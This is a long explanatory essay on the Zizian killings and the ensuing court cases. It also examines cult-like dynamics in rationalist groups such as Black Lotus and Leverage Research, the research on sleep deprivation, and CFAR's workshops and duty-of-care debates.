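# Guarding against cult-like dynamics in rationalist and AI-risk communities after the Zizian killings

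## The Zizians, the killings and the 2025 press coverage

The Zizians are a small circle that gathered around the blogger Ziz LaSota in the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2010s. Most are young, transgender or non-binary, and trained in computing. Police and prosecutors link them to six violent deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. Outsiders coined the name, which LaSota and her associates do not use. They deny being a cult, having a leader or even forming a group. As of early December 2026, no convictions for any of the killings had been publicly reported, so much of what follows about who did what is still allegation.

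The circle broke away from the rationalist community, which formed in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how people deceive themselves and how they might reason better. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum where readers discuss those essays and write their own. He also believes that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone unless somebody first learns to control it, and he co-founded a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work on that problem. The community has combined self-improvement with fear of AI ever since. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded in 2012, taught clear thinking in workshops and also ran programs to bring promising people into AI safety research. Many rationalists live in or near Berkeley, and many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to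 do the most good with limited money and time.

### LaSota, the boats and the 2019 protest

LaSota came from Alaska, where she earned a degree in computer engineering in 2013. She interned at NASA and dropped out of a master's program in Illinois. She was an avid reader of LessWrong and of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel about a scientifically minded Harry. In 2016 she moved to the Bay Area, hoping to find a place among the rationalists and effective altruists.

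Rents were very high, so LaSota turned to living on boats. In 2017 she began recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. The group started on sailboats in the Berkeley Marina, then bought a World War II-era tugboat in Alaska and sailed it to a harbor south of San Francisco. They couldn't manage the upkeep and eventually abandoned the tug, and some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks.

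On her blog, LaSota was developing a doctrine that combined anarchism, a veganism that treats eating meat as a grave crime, and a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting values, with one half perhaps good and the other evil. The group also had its own sleep practice and its own interpretation of a decision theory that Yudkowsky had proposed. After staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events. She and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, ignoring animal welfare and paying off an accuser with donors' money.

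In November 2019 LaSota and three others, some in robes and masks, protested at a retreat center in Occidental, California, where CFAR was holding an event. A group of children was also staying there. After a 911 call, police wrongly believed the protesters had guns, arrived in force and arrested all four. They then sent in a SWAT team because of a fifth person with a hatchet, who turned out to be a maintenance worker. The protesters accused CFAR staff of making a false report and sued the county for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but a court dismissed the suit. Afterward, an anonymous rationalist published a warning that described the group as a cult and named it the "Zizians."

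### The six deaths

The first death came out of a dispute over rent. Curtis Lind kept a boat in the same harbor as the tug, and he let the group move onto a lot he owned in Vallejo, northeast of San Francisco. During the pandemic some of them allegedly stopped paying, and Lind sued. Three of the tenants faced eviction by November 2022, according to prosecutors' account in Courthouse News. Lind, who was 80, said that on November 15 someone called him in to fix a water leak and a group then attacked him. They stabbed him about fifty times, blinded him in one eye and left a sword through his body. When he came round, he shot two of them. Emma Borhanian, 31, who had been at the 2019 protest, died, and the other survived. LaSota had faked her own drowning that August, and Borhanian had reported it.

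Six weeks later, on New Year's Eve, somebody shot Richard Zajko, 72, and Rita Zajko, 69, in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their daughter, who was living in Vermont and had got to know LaSota that year, had fallen out with them. The local prosecutor says Rita texted her that day regretting the rift and got no answer. Court filings quoted by VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, describe footage from a neighbor's doorbell camera in which a car arrives at 11:29 p.m. and a high voice soon afterwards shouts what sounds like "Mom." In January 2023 police went to a Pennsylvania hotel to look for the weapon, where they briefly detained the daughter and also found LaSota, alive. They charged LaSota with disorderly conduct and obstructing the investigation. She got bail, came to court once, and failed to appear in December 2023.

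In January 2025 three more people died within four days. On the 17th someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property in Vallejo. He was 82 and was to be an important witness against his former tenants. On the 20th David Maland, a 44-year-old Border Patrol agent, stopped a car on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont, a few miles from Canada. A young woman from Seattle was driving. Her passenger was Ophelia Bauckholt, a German citizen who had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a trader in New York. Maland stopped the car because a database wrongly showed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Federal agents had been watching the pair for about a week, since a hotel employee reported a gun and black tactical clothing. Prosecutors allege that the driver drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw one as well. At least one agent shot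 back. Maland and Bauckholt died at the scene, and the driver was taken to the hospital.

Personal links connect the cases. Federal prosecutors say the Zajkos' daughter supplied the gun that killed Maland. Reporters found that the man now accused of killing Lind had apparently applied for a marriage license with the driver of the car in Vermont.

VTDigger reports six homicides and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) six killings, which readers could easily mistake for six victims of the group. The six are four people whom associates of LaSota allegedly killed (Lind, the two Zajkos and Maland) and two associates, Borhanian and Bauckholt, whom other people shot during the violence. Some 2026 coverage gives eight deaths. Prosecutors have not described a seventh or eighth homicide, so the higher number presumably adds suicides among LaSota's associates, at least one of which occurred in 2018.

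### The court cases to December 2026

Seven associates were facing charges in three states at the start of 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

Two of them are Lind's former tenants in California. Lind shot Borhanian, but prosecutors charge the two with her murder on the theory that the attack forced him to defend himself and that the attackers are responsible for her death. Doubts about one defendant's fitness to stand trial have repeatedly delayed the case, and the trial should now start in January 2027. A third defendant, a computer scientist who was 22 at the time, faces a capital charge in Lind's killing. Open Vallejo (2025) reported that the complaint accuses him of lying in wait for Lind to stop him from testifying. Hopkins, also of Open Vallejo, covered the hearing in March 2025 and reported that he pleaded not guilty.

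The newest case is in Pennsylvania, where District Attorney Tanner Rouse charged the Zajkos' daughter on June 24, 2026, after three and a half years of investigation, with two counts of first-degree murder, along with burglary and conspiracy. She has denied any part in the deaths, and in court filings she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. That is hard to reconcile with the police description of two shell casings near the bodies and no gun. The prosecution's account is also incomplete. Rouse says he is certain that she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but also that he does not know who was with her, is not sure who fired, and has no "smoking gun." She has written from jail that she and her friends are innocent of every charge and that people in the Bay Area tech world are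 trying to discredit them.

In Vermont, the driver has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland, and the government intends to seek the death penalty. Little else has happened in the case, and the defense blames the prosecution. *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), in Vermont Business Magazine, describes a July 2026 motion in which her lawyer complained that he had received only limited evidence after 18 months and that officers might delete material from their private phones. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported on the September 28 hearing, the first in more than a year. Judge Christina Reiss told both sides that she would now supervise the exchange of evidence, and she set another hearing for November 23. The Zajkos' daughter also faces a federal charge in Vermont for allegedly lying when she bought guns.

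LaSota's cases are in Maryland. Police arrested her there in February 2025, along with the Zajkos' daughter and another associate, after a landowner in Frostburg complained about people in box trucks on his property. All three face state charges over guns, LSD and trespassing. In January 2026, LaSota complained that prosecutors were pressing them to accept plea deals, according to the Associated Press story *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The trial was postponed from February to June, and the charges were still pending in late June.

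Only LaSota also faces a federal charge, for possessing firearms while a fugitive. The weapons included a .50 caliber rifle, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. She pleaded not guilty in November 2025 and told the court that the case was part of a "genocide" against transgender people, The Banner reported. In March 2026 her lawyer questioned whether she was competent to stand trial, and Judge James Bredar ordered a psychiatric evaluation. In November 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would conduct her own defense. American courts allow defendants to represent themselves only if they are competent to stand trial, so the judge has presumably found her competent. Prosecutors have not publicly charged LaSota with any of the six deaths.

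Only the case over the 2019 protest has produced a plea. In April 2026, one of the four protesters pleaded no contest to misdemeanors and was sentenced. That protester told *Rolling Stone* they had broken with the others in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and nobody has reported any link between that protester and the killings.

### What the coverage claimed

Reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle and Open Vallejo worked out many of the connections in the last days of January 2025. The national press followed, and much of it looked for an explanation in the group's ideas. Evan Ratliff's long reconstruction in *Wired* in February traced the quarrel with CFAR and MIRI. It gave weight to "heroic responsibility," the idea in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel that whoever sees that something must be done is responsible for getting it done, whatever anyone else does. In March the *Guardian* ran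 J. Oliver Conroy's article under the headline *They wanted to save us from a dark AI future. Then six people were killed*. Christopher Beam's July article in the *New York Times*, which became the main reference for later argument, had a nearly identical headline, *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started*. It is difficult to read either headline without inferring that the wish to save the world led to the killings, though neither states this.

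Beam's article is more careful than its headline. He describes LaSota wearing a black cape and calling herself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and describes associates of hers who had worked or interned at Google, Oracle and NASA. He compares the group to the Manson Family, but he also writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental illness.

The court record, though limited, mostly supports his view. The alleged motive for killing Lind was to silence a witness, and the earlier attack on him followed a fight over rent. Asked why the Zajkos died, Rouse said it was hard to speculate. The shooting in Vermont began with a traffic stop, and nobody has explained what the people in the car were doing there. AI is not an alleged motive in any of the reported charges. A broader ideological motive is harder to rule out. According to The Philadelphia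 Inquirer, prosecutors call the group extremists who turn to violence when someone challenges their worldview. The man accused of killing Lind also dictated a letter of about 1,500 words to reporters over a jail phone, addressed to Yudkowsky, whom he said he had once followed. Yudkowsky refused to read it, telling the Chronicle that "audience should not be a reward for crime."

News outlets led with different traits of the group. The Associated Press listed radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and, last, AI. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) opened with a "transgender death-obsessed cult." The Philadelphia Inquirer described a philosophy of deciding by reason and logic instead of emotion, which roughly fits rationalists in general and doesn't distinguish the people in jail from the thousands of others. Someone who read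 only Beam's article in the *Times* would meet the community through its worst offshoot. A month later, in August 2025, the *Times* published a gentler article about the rationalists that didn't mention the Zizians.

### The first response on LessWrong

The community had begun its own public discussion months before either article. In January 2025, while reporters were still establishing who the suspects were, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, opened a discussion there titled *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*. Working out what had happened partly meant asking about people whom rationalists had met. LaSota had moved in their circles for years, and Bauckholt had become interested in the community after a CFAR event in 2019. Deciding how to respond was awkward because some rationalists had already responded years earlier, and the group had kept recruiting.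 CFAR had shut LaSota out of its events, and an anonymous community member had posted a warning online. Bauckholt cut off her friends in the fall of 2023, four years after that warning appeared.

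## High-demand groups and charismatic leaders

The anonymous 2019 warning called LaSota's circle a cult. People apply that word to so many churches, diets and companies that it often conveys little more than dislike. The narrower term "high-demand group" means a group that claims most of its members' time, loyalty and private life and makes leaving hard. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 LessWrong post about a research organization in Oakland, uses this term and keeps to the group's structure, such as where members lived and what they had to sign. It leaves open whether the project was worthwhile.

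A hospital or start-up may demand eighty hours a week from its staff, but it rarely chooses their friends, and anyone who quits keeps their home. An odd subculture can have stranger beliefs than most cults and still ask little of its members, who come and go. When people call a high-demand group a cult, they usually mean that it also exploits its members or has a leader whom nobody may question. That leader is often charismatic in the sociological sense, meaning that followers obey because they believe the leader has special insight, and no office limits what the leader may ask. But a group can be demanding without any of these traits, and some demanding groups benefit their members.

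Clearer Thinking, a website with free reasoning tools, has data on what people mean when they call a group a cult. Its online test asks users to rate a group from 0 to 4 on fifteen traits, and then to say, from 0 to 100%, how much of a cult it is. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reported on 1,528 people who completed the test, and calculated correlations only for current and former members of the groups they rated. Discouraging outside information correlated most strongly with the cult rating. Unusual predictions about the future had the weakest correlation (r = 0.36), followed by unusual practices (r = 0.41), while most of the other traits had correlations above 0.5. In a regression on all fifteen traits, which explained 63% of the variation in the ratings, pressure to conform was the best predictor, and neither unusual predictions nor heavy demands on time were statistically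 significant.

These results measure perception, not harm. The same people rated each group's traits and judged whether it was a cult, so someone who had already decided that a former church was a cult may have rated it harshly on everything. They had also chosen to take a cult test. Still, a strange forecast is about the weakest sign on the list, so the results are a reason to hesitate before thinking that rationalists look like a cult because they expect AI to kill everyone. Long hours are also a poor sign, presumably because demanding jobs and hobbies take them too. People react mostly to control over information and relationships, which also makes a group hard to leave.

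### Is the whole community a high-demand group?

Rationalists have argued among themselves about whether their movement is a cult. *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult*, a LessWrong post replying to one that took the opposite view, defines a cult as an ideology that wins support through "anti-epistemology," roughly, habits that keep believers from noticing contradictions. One of its examples is LessWrong's voting system, which gives established users more votes and so tends to bury unwelcome views such as egoism. Another is the drowning child story that effective altruists use to introduce their movement, which may persuade people to make donations that conflict with what they really want. Commenters objected that this definition would make a cult of a supermarket that falsely advertises the best deals. The author agreed that nearly every large group has some of these features and rated rationalism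 five out of ten and Mormonism nine, but called the numbers random.

The post defending the rationalist community goes through ten common warning signs of a cult and concedes only one, that followers never feel good enough. But several of the ten concern an all-powerful leader, which the community doesn't have, since rationalists admire Yudkowsky but often contradict him. A list like that could also clear a group whose members harm each other without a leader's orders.

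We get a clearer answer by asking what the community demands and how hard it is to leave. Thousands of people are rationalists only in that they read certain essays and go to meetups. They can stop whenever they like, and many who now call themselves "post-rationalists" have kept their old friends. Leaving is much harder for someone in Berkeley whose employer, housemates and partner are all rationalists, even though nobody planned it that way. So the community as a whole isn't a high-demand group, but a few people live in it as if it were, and some small groups within it have fit the definition very well.

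### Brennan's interviews

The most detailed comparison of those small groups is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several of the groups, including the Zizians, and also talked to people who knew the community in its early days. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless.

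Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These connections made people who distrust reporters unusually frank, but they also meant that Brennan was judging people in the same community. Ten interviews can show how a group worked from the inside, and are more convincing where members of different groups describe the same thing, but they can't show how common such groups are or whether rationalists produce more of them than churches or start-ups do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Most interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs more than the social pressure, but people's memories of their own motives can't settle which mattered more. The study is weakest on the Zizians, since hardly anyone who has left that circle talks about it, and Brennan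 admits to speculating about what happened inside it.

Brennan's best question was what people did all day. In Benton House, an early group house for talented young rationalists, they learned to drive, found programming jobs and played games that tested how well they judged their own certainty. The house was demanding, and one resident got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He had arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he now works as a programmer. People from the troubled groups, by contrast, remembered endless talk about psychology and about each other, including tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that someone meant to let the others down.

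### Black Lotus and Leverage Research

Black Lotus was a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill. The group borrowed ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about magicians, as a way to get past social norms and take charge of one's life. Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, which gave him a great deal of control over the others. He also persuaded some of them that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that any amount of time, money or care they gave him was therefore well spent.

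He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and he would dissect outsiders' choices to reveal their hidden motives. A member who believes this has little reason to trust a worried friend outside the group. One interviewee thought this teaching did more harm than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to trust people again.

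If a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others what they thought. Three might tell him he was wrong, but he would send only the fourth, who agreed with him, to talk to the objector. The trick works even on a fairly skeptical group. If each of four followers has a one in four chance of siding with the leader, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 68%.

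Brennan concludes that Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill, and some members have good memories of it. One had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he found he could run a team of a dozen people.

Leverage Research is a harder case. Its main founder was Geoff Anders, a philosopher with his own theory of psychology. The original project began in 2011 and broke up in 2019. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, Laurenson calls Anders charismatic and notes that few staff had professional training in psychology. They nevertheless held "debugging" sessions meant to find and fix faults in each other's thinking. According to the anonymous 2021 post, employees had to take these sessions with a trainer who also evaluated their work, perhaps half the members lived in the building where they worked, and members signed agreements that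 forbade them to publish almost anything.

Brennan's interviewees nonetheless insisted that Leverage had no single wrongdoer. In the worst teams, everyone was both victim and perpetrator, and a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might lie awake with panic attacks from sessions she had undergone herself. Leverage supplied work, housing, meals, transport and therapy, and its researchers mostly socialized and dated within the group. Much of this began as a way to save money or be kind, but some people found themselves helpless when they left. Leverage was reluctant to fire people, so it moved them to other teams, even when they were hurting others or being hurt by the techniques.

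The teams also kept their research secret from each other, so the saner teams couldn't see what was happening in the others. Some researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons," at first as a metaphor. Later, many took the occult seriously, and toward the end rival factions fought each other with rituals.

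Teams with a practical goal, such as the one that started a cryptocurrency, did better. Colleagues regarded the teams that spent their days debugging each other as more cultish. This comparison is better evidence than the contrast with Benton House because the teams had the same founder and employer. But it wasn't an experiment, so the difference may have arisen because steadier people chose to work on the cryptocurrency.

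Former members disagree about much of this. One replied anonymously to the anonymous post, saying that debugging was optional, that trainers didn't evaluate anyone's work and that the secrecy rules were milder than those of ordinary companies. That person had hardly noticed Anders's leadership for years, but knew at least two colleagues whom Leverage had harmed. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published a long account under her own name in October 2021, which some readers found much more damning than the anonymous post. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent a couple of months there in 2014 vouched for much of what she wrote. They remembered eighty-hour weeks and a plan to turn the staff into people like Elon Musk, but hadn't come across a nondisclosure agreement or any talk of demons. These accounts may well all be honest, since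 teams differed greatly and the worst problems came late.

In 2019, Leverage's spokesperson, Larissa, had already described the early organization as essentially a small community that experimented with ways of doing research, an unusual description for an employer. After Curzi's account, Anders offered to pay for former employees' therapy. Leverage also held an inquiry, which estimated in April 2022 that three to five of about 45 people had had extremely negative experiences. That may be too low, because some of the unhappiest people refused to talk to the investigators. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and once interned at Leverage, makes graver accusations. In remarks reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, he says that Leverage planted spies in other organizations and that several people there had what he would call psychotic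 breaks. He complains that Laurenson's history leaves out the spying and makes the collapse look like nobody's fault.

### Why skeptics defer to a leader

Rationalists pride themselves on thinking for themselves, yet some hand their judgment to leaders like Dill or Anders. In Brennan's account, they first discover that the experts are wrong about something important, and naturally try to work the matter out alone. Most find that they can't do better than the experts, so they look for someone who can. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and LaSota's circle, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

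A follower who trusts a leader's special insight gives up two checks on error. Ordinary experts are often wrong, but rivals, reviewers and professional bodies sometimes catch their mistakes. People who reason for themselves can at least notice when an argument fails. If the leader's supposed insight is about the follower's own hidden motives, the follower's disagreement can be mistaken for a symptom of those motives.

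Deference is common and usually does little damage. Many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones, and Brennan thinks this only leads to some poorly considered opinions about charities. Deference becomes dangerous when combined with "taking ideas seriously," the rationalist virtue of acting on everything that follows from one's beliefs. Most people who half believe a strange theory don't act on it, but a rationalist may reorganize their life around it. If the theory is someone else's, they may do this without understanding it well enough to notice its flaws.

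### Brennan's advice

Brennan ends with rules for people who might join such a group and for those around them. Nobody has tested whether the rules work, but each addresses something that went wrong in the groups above.

The plainest lesson of Leverage is to keep work, housing and therapy separate, because a quarrel with an employer there could also put someone's home and access to their therapist at risk. Keeping them separate is expensive in the Bay Area. Leverage saved money by sharing a building, and high rents drove LaSota's friends onto boats and then onto Lind's lot. People who move across the country for a job may also welcome housing that comes with it.

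Friends outside the group are a remedy for Dill's habit of choosing who would answer an objection. Brennan adds that when everyone seems to believe something, members should check the argument or ask someone they didn't meet through the group. This takes time, and outsiders will be wrong about some things when the group is right, as many were about masks early in the pandemic. Consulting outsiders is hardest for people who found little acceptance elsewhere. Brennan says that transgender people, whose families often cut them off, are overrepresented in the troubled groups.

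Brennan also recommends work that has some external measure of success. People can check whether a program runs or a dome in the desert stays up, but they can reconcile a theory about a housemate's motives with anything the housemate does. However, some worthwhile research gives no clear result for years, and applying this rule strictly would push people toward whatever is easy to measure.

The advice not to join a demanding group if you have nowhere else to go is about how hard it would be to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organization, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to push back or quit. Savings, a spare room at a friend's house or another job offer would all help. Unfortunately, the rule also keeps out the people with the most to gain. It would have excluded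 the Benton House resident who arrived unemployed and depressed and was helped by living there.

Brennan advises everyone else to stay in touch with people in a group that is going wrong, and to have normal conversations with them without attacking the group or making them defend it. Those people then have someone to check their thinking with and somewhere to go if they leave. This is hard for the friend, who has to listen to talk they find alarming and may seem to approve of it.

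### Keeping people out

A community can also keep a dangerous person out, but CFAR was slow to do this with both LaSota and Dill. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR program, but others overruled her, and CFAR stopped inviting LaSota only later. An earlier refusal would have denied LaSota a place to meet recruits, though it could not have stopped people from reading her blog. According to Brennan, the man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

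The record on Dill is fuller because CFAR published a long account of its mistakes in 2019, after shorter statements the previous fall. Dill attended two of its workshops and helped at three other events. At one of these, a 2017 summer program for high school students, he invited a minor to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and staff had to step in. After that, CFAR kept him away from youth programs, but not from everything else. In January 2018, a former partner accused him of abuse before a CFAR panel that decided who could attend its events. In April, the panel advised against a ban. Its report left out the accusations to protect privacy but repeated Dill's own account of himself almost word for word. CFAR's leaders accepted the report, then changed their minds in September, when three public posts described the alleged abuse. CFAR now believes that he abused at least two partners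 physically, sexually and emotionally.

Dill still has defenders. In *Brent Dill*, Defender of the Basic says the portrayal of him as a monster is an invention that nobody has checked. But CFAR did review the case, and it had a strong incentive to conclude that it had done nothing wrong. Critics on LessWrong have the opposite complaint, that CFAR's staff saw more than they admit. CFAR says most of its staff didn't know about the abuse until it became public. Salamon has written that she should have understood much sooner what Dill was doing.

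Yudkowsky attributes part of the trouble to the community's early days, when, he has said, many rationalists thought it important to tolerate "weird people." He said some of those who came for the tolerance turned out to be truly crazy, in a way that spread to others. But the same tolerance gave a home to many harmless people who had trouble finding one, and weirdness would have been a poor test for judging Dill. CFAR had better evidence: staff found him manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethics, he had talked of taking control of the organization, and a search of his old writings would have shown that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

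Exclusion also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Leverage's staff had to justify or apologize for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was off. The former employee who defended Leverage said the worst part of working there was the hostility of other rationalists, which included hate mail. In 2021 Leverage announced that it would publicly dissociate itself from the community.

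Brennan's advice to stay in touch partly addresses this, and it doesn't rule out bans. An organizer can ban Dill from events while his followers' friends keep inviting them to dinner. Friends of the Zizians could seldom stay in touch, because the Zizians tended to cut them off. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had joined was that they went silent online for some months, and that the next news of them was that the police wanted them for murder.

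## Sleep deprivation, psychological techniques and apocalyptic scrupulosity

The Zizians practiced "unihemispheric sleep," in which half of the brain supposedly sleeps while the other half stays awake. Dolphins and some birds do sleep this way. According to Mojave's *The Zizians*, the pseudonymous warning that gave the group its name, LaSota taught that people could too. She believed that each half of the brain is a complete person, good or bad, who can never change, and that half-sleep lets someone tell the two apart. In her theory, about one person in twenty had one good half, and far fewer had two. She counted herself among those with two, and told almost everyone she recruited that only one of their halves was good. A recruit who believed this had a reason to distrust their own objections, since any of them might come from the bad half.

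Brain anatomy doesn't support the practice, which assumes that each eye sends signals only to the opposite hemisphere. That is nearly true of mice and rabbits. In humans, as commenters in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond* pointed out, about 45% of the fibers from each eye stay on their own side and the rest cross, so each eye sends signals to both hemispheres almost equally. People who experience several identities may also have more than two, and each identity can use both hands. The theory probably sounds plausible because surgery to cut the main connection between the hemispheres has had strange results in some patients, but the Zizians hadn't had that surgery.

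Some people who tried the practice may still have felt split in two. The commenters think this happens because an exhausted, drowsy person who expects to find a second self is very open to suggestion, and then takes the result as proof of the theory. Mojave also suspects the practice may create the second personality it is supposed to reveal.

Mojave links the practice to the suicide of one of LaSota's associates in 2018. An unnamed person "familiar with the matter" said LaSota had led sessions with the associate, who then began using the practice in place of real sleep. Mojave thinks lost sleep, the sessions and the associate's existing suicidal impulses probably combined to cause a breakdown. This is a secondhand account from an opponent of the group, and no court has examined it. Lost sleep may well have contributed, but nobody can say how much.

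### What sleep loss does

The practice deprived people of sleep. The most relevant experiment on the effects of sleep loss, reported in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda et al., 2016), tested compliance. Researchers gave 88 people computer tasks and warned them never to press the escape key. Some participants later slept in the laboratory while others stayed up all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. Half of the sleepless participants signed at the first request, compared with 18% of the rested ones, which is a large difference after one night without sleep. Signing had little consequence for the participants, so the result may not carry over to serious decisions.

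Sleep deprivation also impairs judgment. Killgore, Balkin and Wesensten (2006), in *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, had 34 people play a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money overall. When rested, the participants learned to avoid those decks, but after two nights without sleep they increasingly chose them.

The evidence linking sleep loss to psychosis is about mild symptoms. In *Disrupting Sleep*, Reeve and colleagues (2018) limited 68 volunteers to four hours of sleep a night for three nights and compared their symptoms with those after three normal nights. The short nights increased paranoia, hallucination-like experiences and muddled thinking, but not grandiosity. In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health*, Freeman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,755 British students with insomnia to online sleep therapy or their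 usual care. After ten weeks, the therapy group slept much better and had slightly less paranoia (by 0.19 standard deviations) and slightly fewer hallucinations (by 0.24). Poor sleep therefore helps cause such experiences, though the average effect is small and the serious danger is presumably to people already prone to psychosis.

Brennan thinks half-sleep probably made the Zizians worse at reasoning. The experiments make that easy to believe, but they don't show how much sleep any particular member lost, or whether the lost sleep affected anything that member did.

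### Debugging

Debugging can wear people down even in a group that has no theory about sleep. Brennan argues that five straight hours of discussing everyone's feelings can make any conflict, however small, seem hugely important and impossible to solve. Brennan's warning signs are that these conversations last for hours and crowd out the rest of life, that they are about the members themselves and not psychology in general, and that nobody enjoys them.

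CFAR also develops mental techniques, but it never got as bad as Leverage. Brennan attributes this to the way CFAR tests new techniques. It mostly tries them on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and keeps those that seem to leave people happier and better off. An hour is too short to exhaust anyone, and volunteers who dislike a technique can go home, which was much harder to do at Leverage.

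CFAR's staff also used the techniques on each other, which makes the contrast less clean. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a fundraising post from December 2025, Anna Salamon writes that some of this now seems "unwholesome" to her. She thinks the techniques are fine when a person uses them freely, but doubtful when someone who cares about a project uses them to push a colleague to work harder on it. She compares the old staff to a traveling band, often exhausted and always having to put on the next show. CFAR has also dropped Internal Double Crux, a technique in which people negotiate between conflicting parts of themselves. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* describes it as often harmful.

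### CFAR's 2025 workshops

In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (September 2025), Salamon announced two pilot workshops after about five years in which CFAR had done little. About 25 people would spend four and a half days in a shared house, taking classes and talking late into the evening, for a fee of $2,000 to $5,000. She advised anyone with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask their psychiatrist. She also asked everyone not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs, or at least not to share them.

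Earlier incidents help explain the drug request. Of about 1,800 people who had attended CFAR's longer events, Salamon knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during a workshop or shortly afterward. Both had had milder episodes before, and one of them, around 2018, had taken cannabis from another participant without the staff knowing. That rate, about one in 900, counts only the cases that CFAR heard about. For comparison, Salamon knows of one episode among people CFAR had accepted who hadn't yet attended, but we can't learn much from that without knowing how many people were waiting, or for how long.

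One commenter found the discussion too calm. Rationality is supposed to make people better at telling what is real, the commenter argued, and psychosis is an inability to do that, so a workshop that sometimes sets off psychosis ought to alarm its organizers. Salamon replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours trying to understand the problem. People who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her about similar cases, and she suspects that the danger arises whenever a mind tries to reorganize itself. If she is right, the risk may be typical of such programs, but the workshops CFAR sells still carry it.

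She also admitted that CFAR's workshops lack what she calls "grounding data," quick physical-world checks of whether a new way of thinking works. At Burning Man, she noted, people who are experimenting with their identities may also have to repair an electronic sculpture after a windstorm. She asked readers what could serve the same purpose at CFAR, and they suggested drawing, wood carving and data puzzles with known answers.

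The harshest response came from Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, ran its curriculum and wrote its handbook. He said he would strongly discourage friends and family from going, because he had reason to believe that "duty-of-care will not be reliably discharged." According to Sabien, several people on staff in both 2017 and 2025 often had agendas of their own, and a participant's interests might come second, third or lower. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, which leaves up to 90 people out of 1,800. Sabien also pointed out that if a few people are harmed and the rest are well treated, most attendees will honestly say that nothing was wrong.

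He gave no specific incidents, citing constraints he couldn't discuss, and another commenter objected that nobody can answer or check a charge like that. Salamon denied the central claim. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety work. A former colleague who helped run recruiting workshops for MIRI remembered some tension between supporting people and assessing them, but no case of exploitation. But Salamon granted that workshops like these are "a somewhat risky activity," and that she had harmed people by probing parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure. She said most of them were not ordinary workshop participants, and many were desperate to be useful to AI safety.

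In the December post, Salamon moves further toward Sabien's position, though she doesn't concede his charge. She writes that in the old days she was frightened about AI all the time and judged guests too much by what they could do about it. She worries that guests who learn to defer to instructors about strange things to do with their minds, because it might somehow help with AI, may later defer to a cult leader in the same way. She wants to make all instructors very part-time, so that their income and sense of purpose don't depend on CFAR, and to stop asking anyone to make sacrifices for a distant payoff. She would rather close CFAR than go back, but she also says that safety is not CFAR's highest priority.

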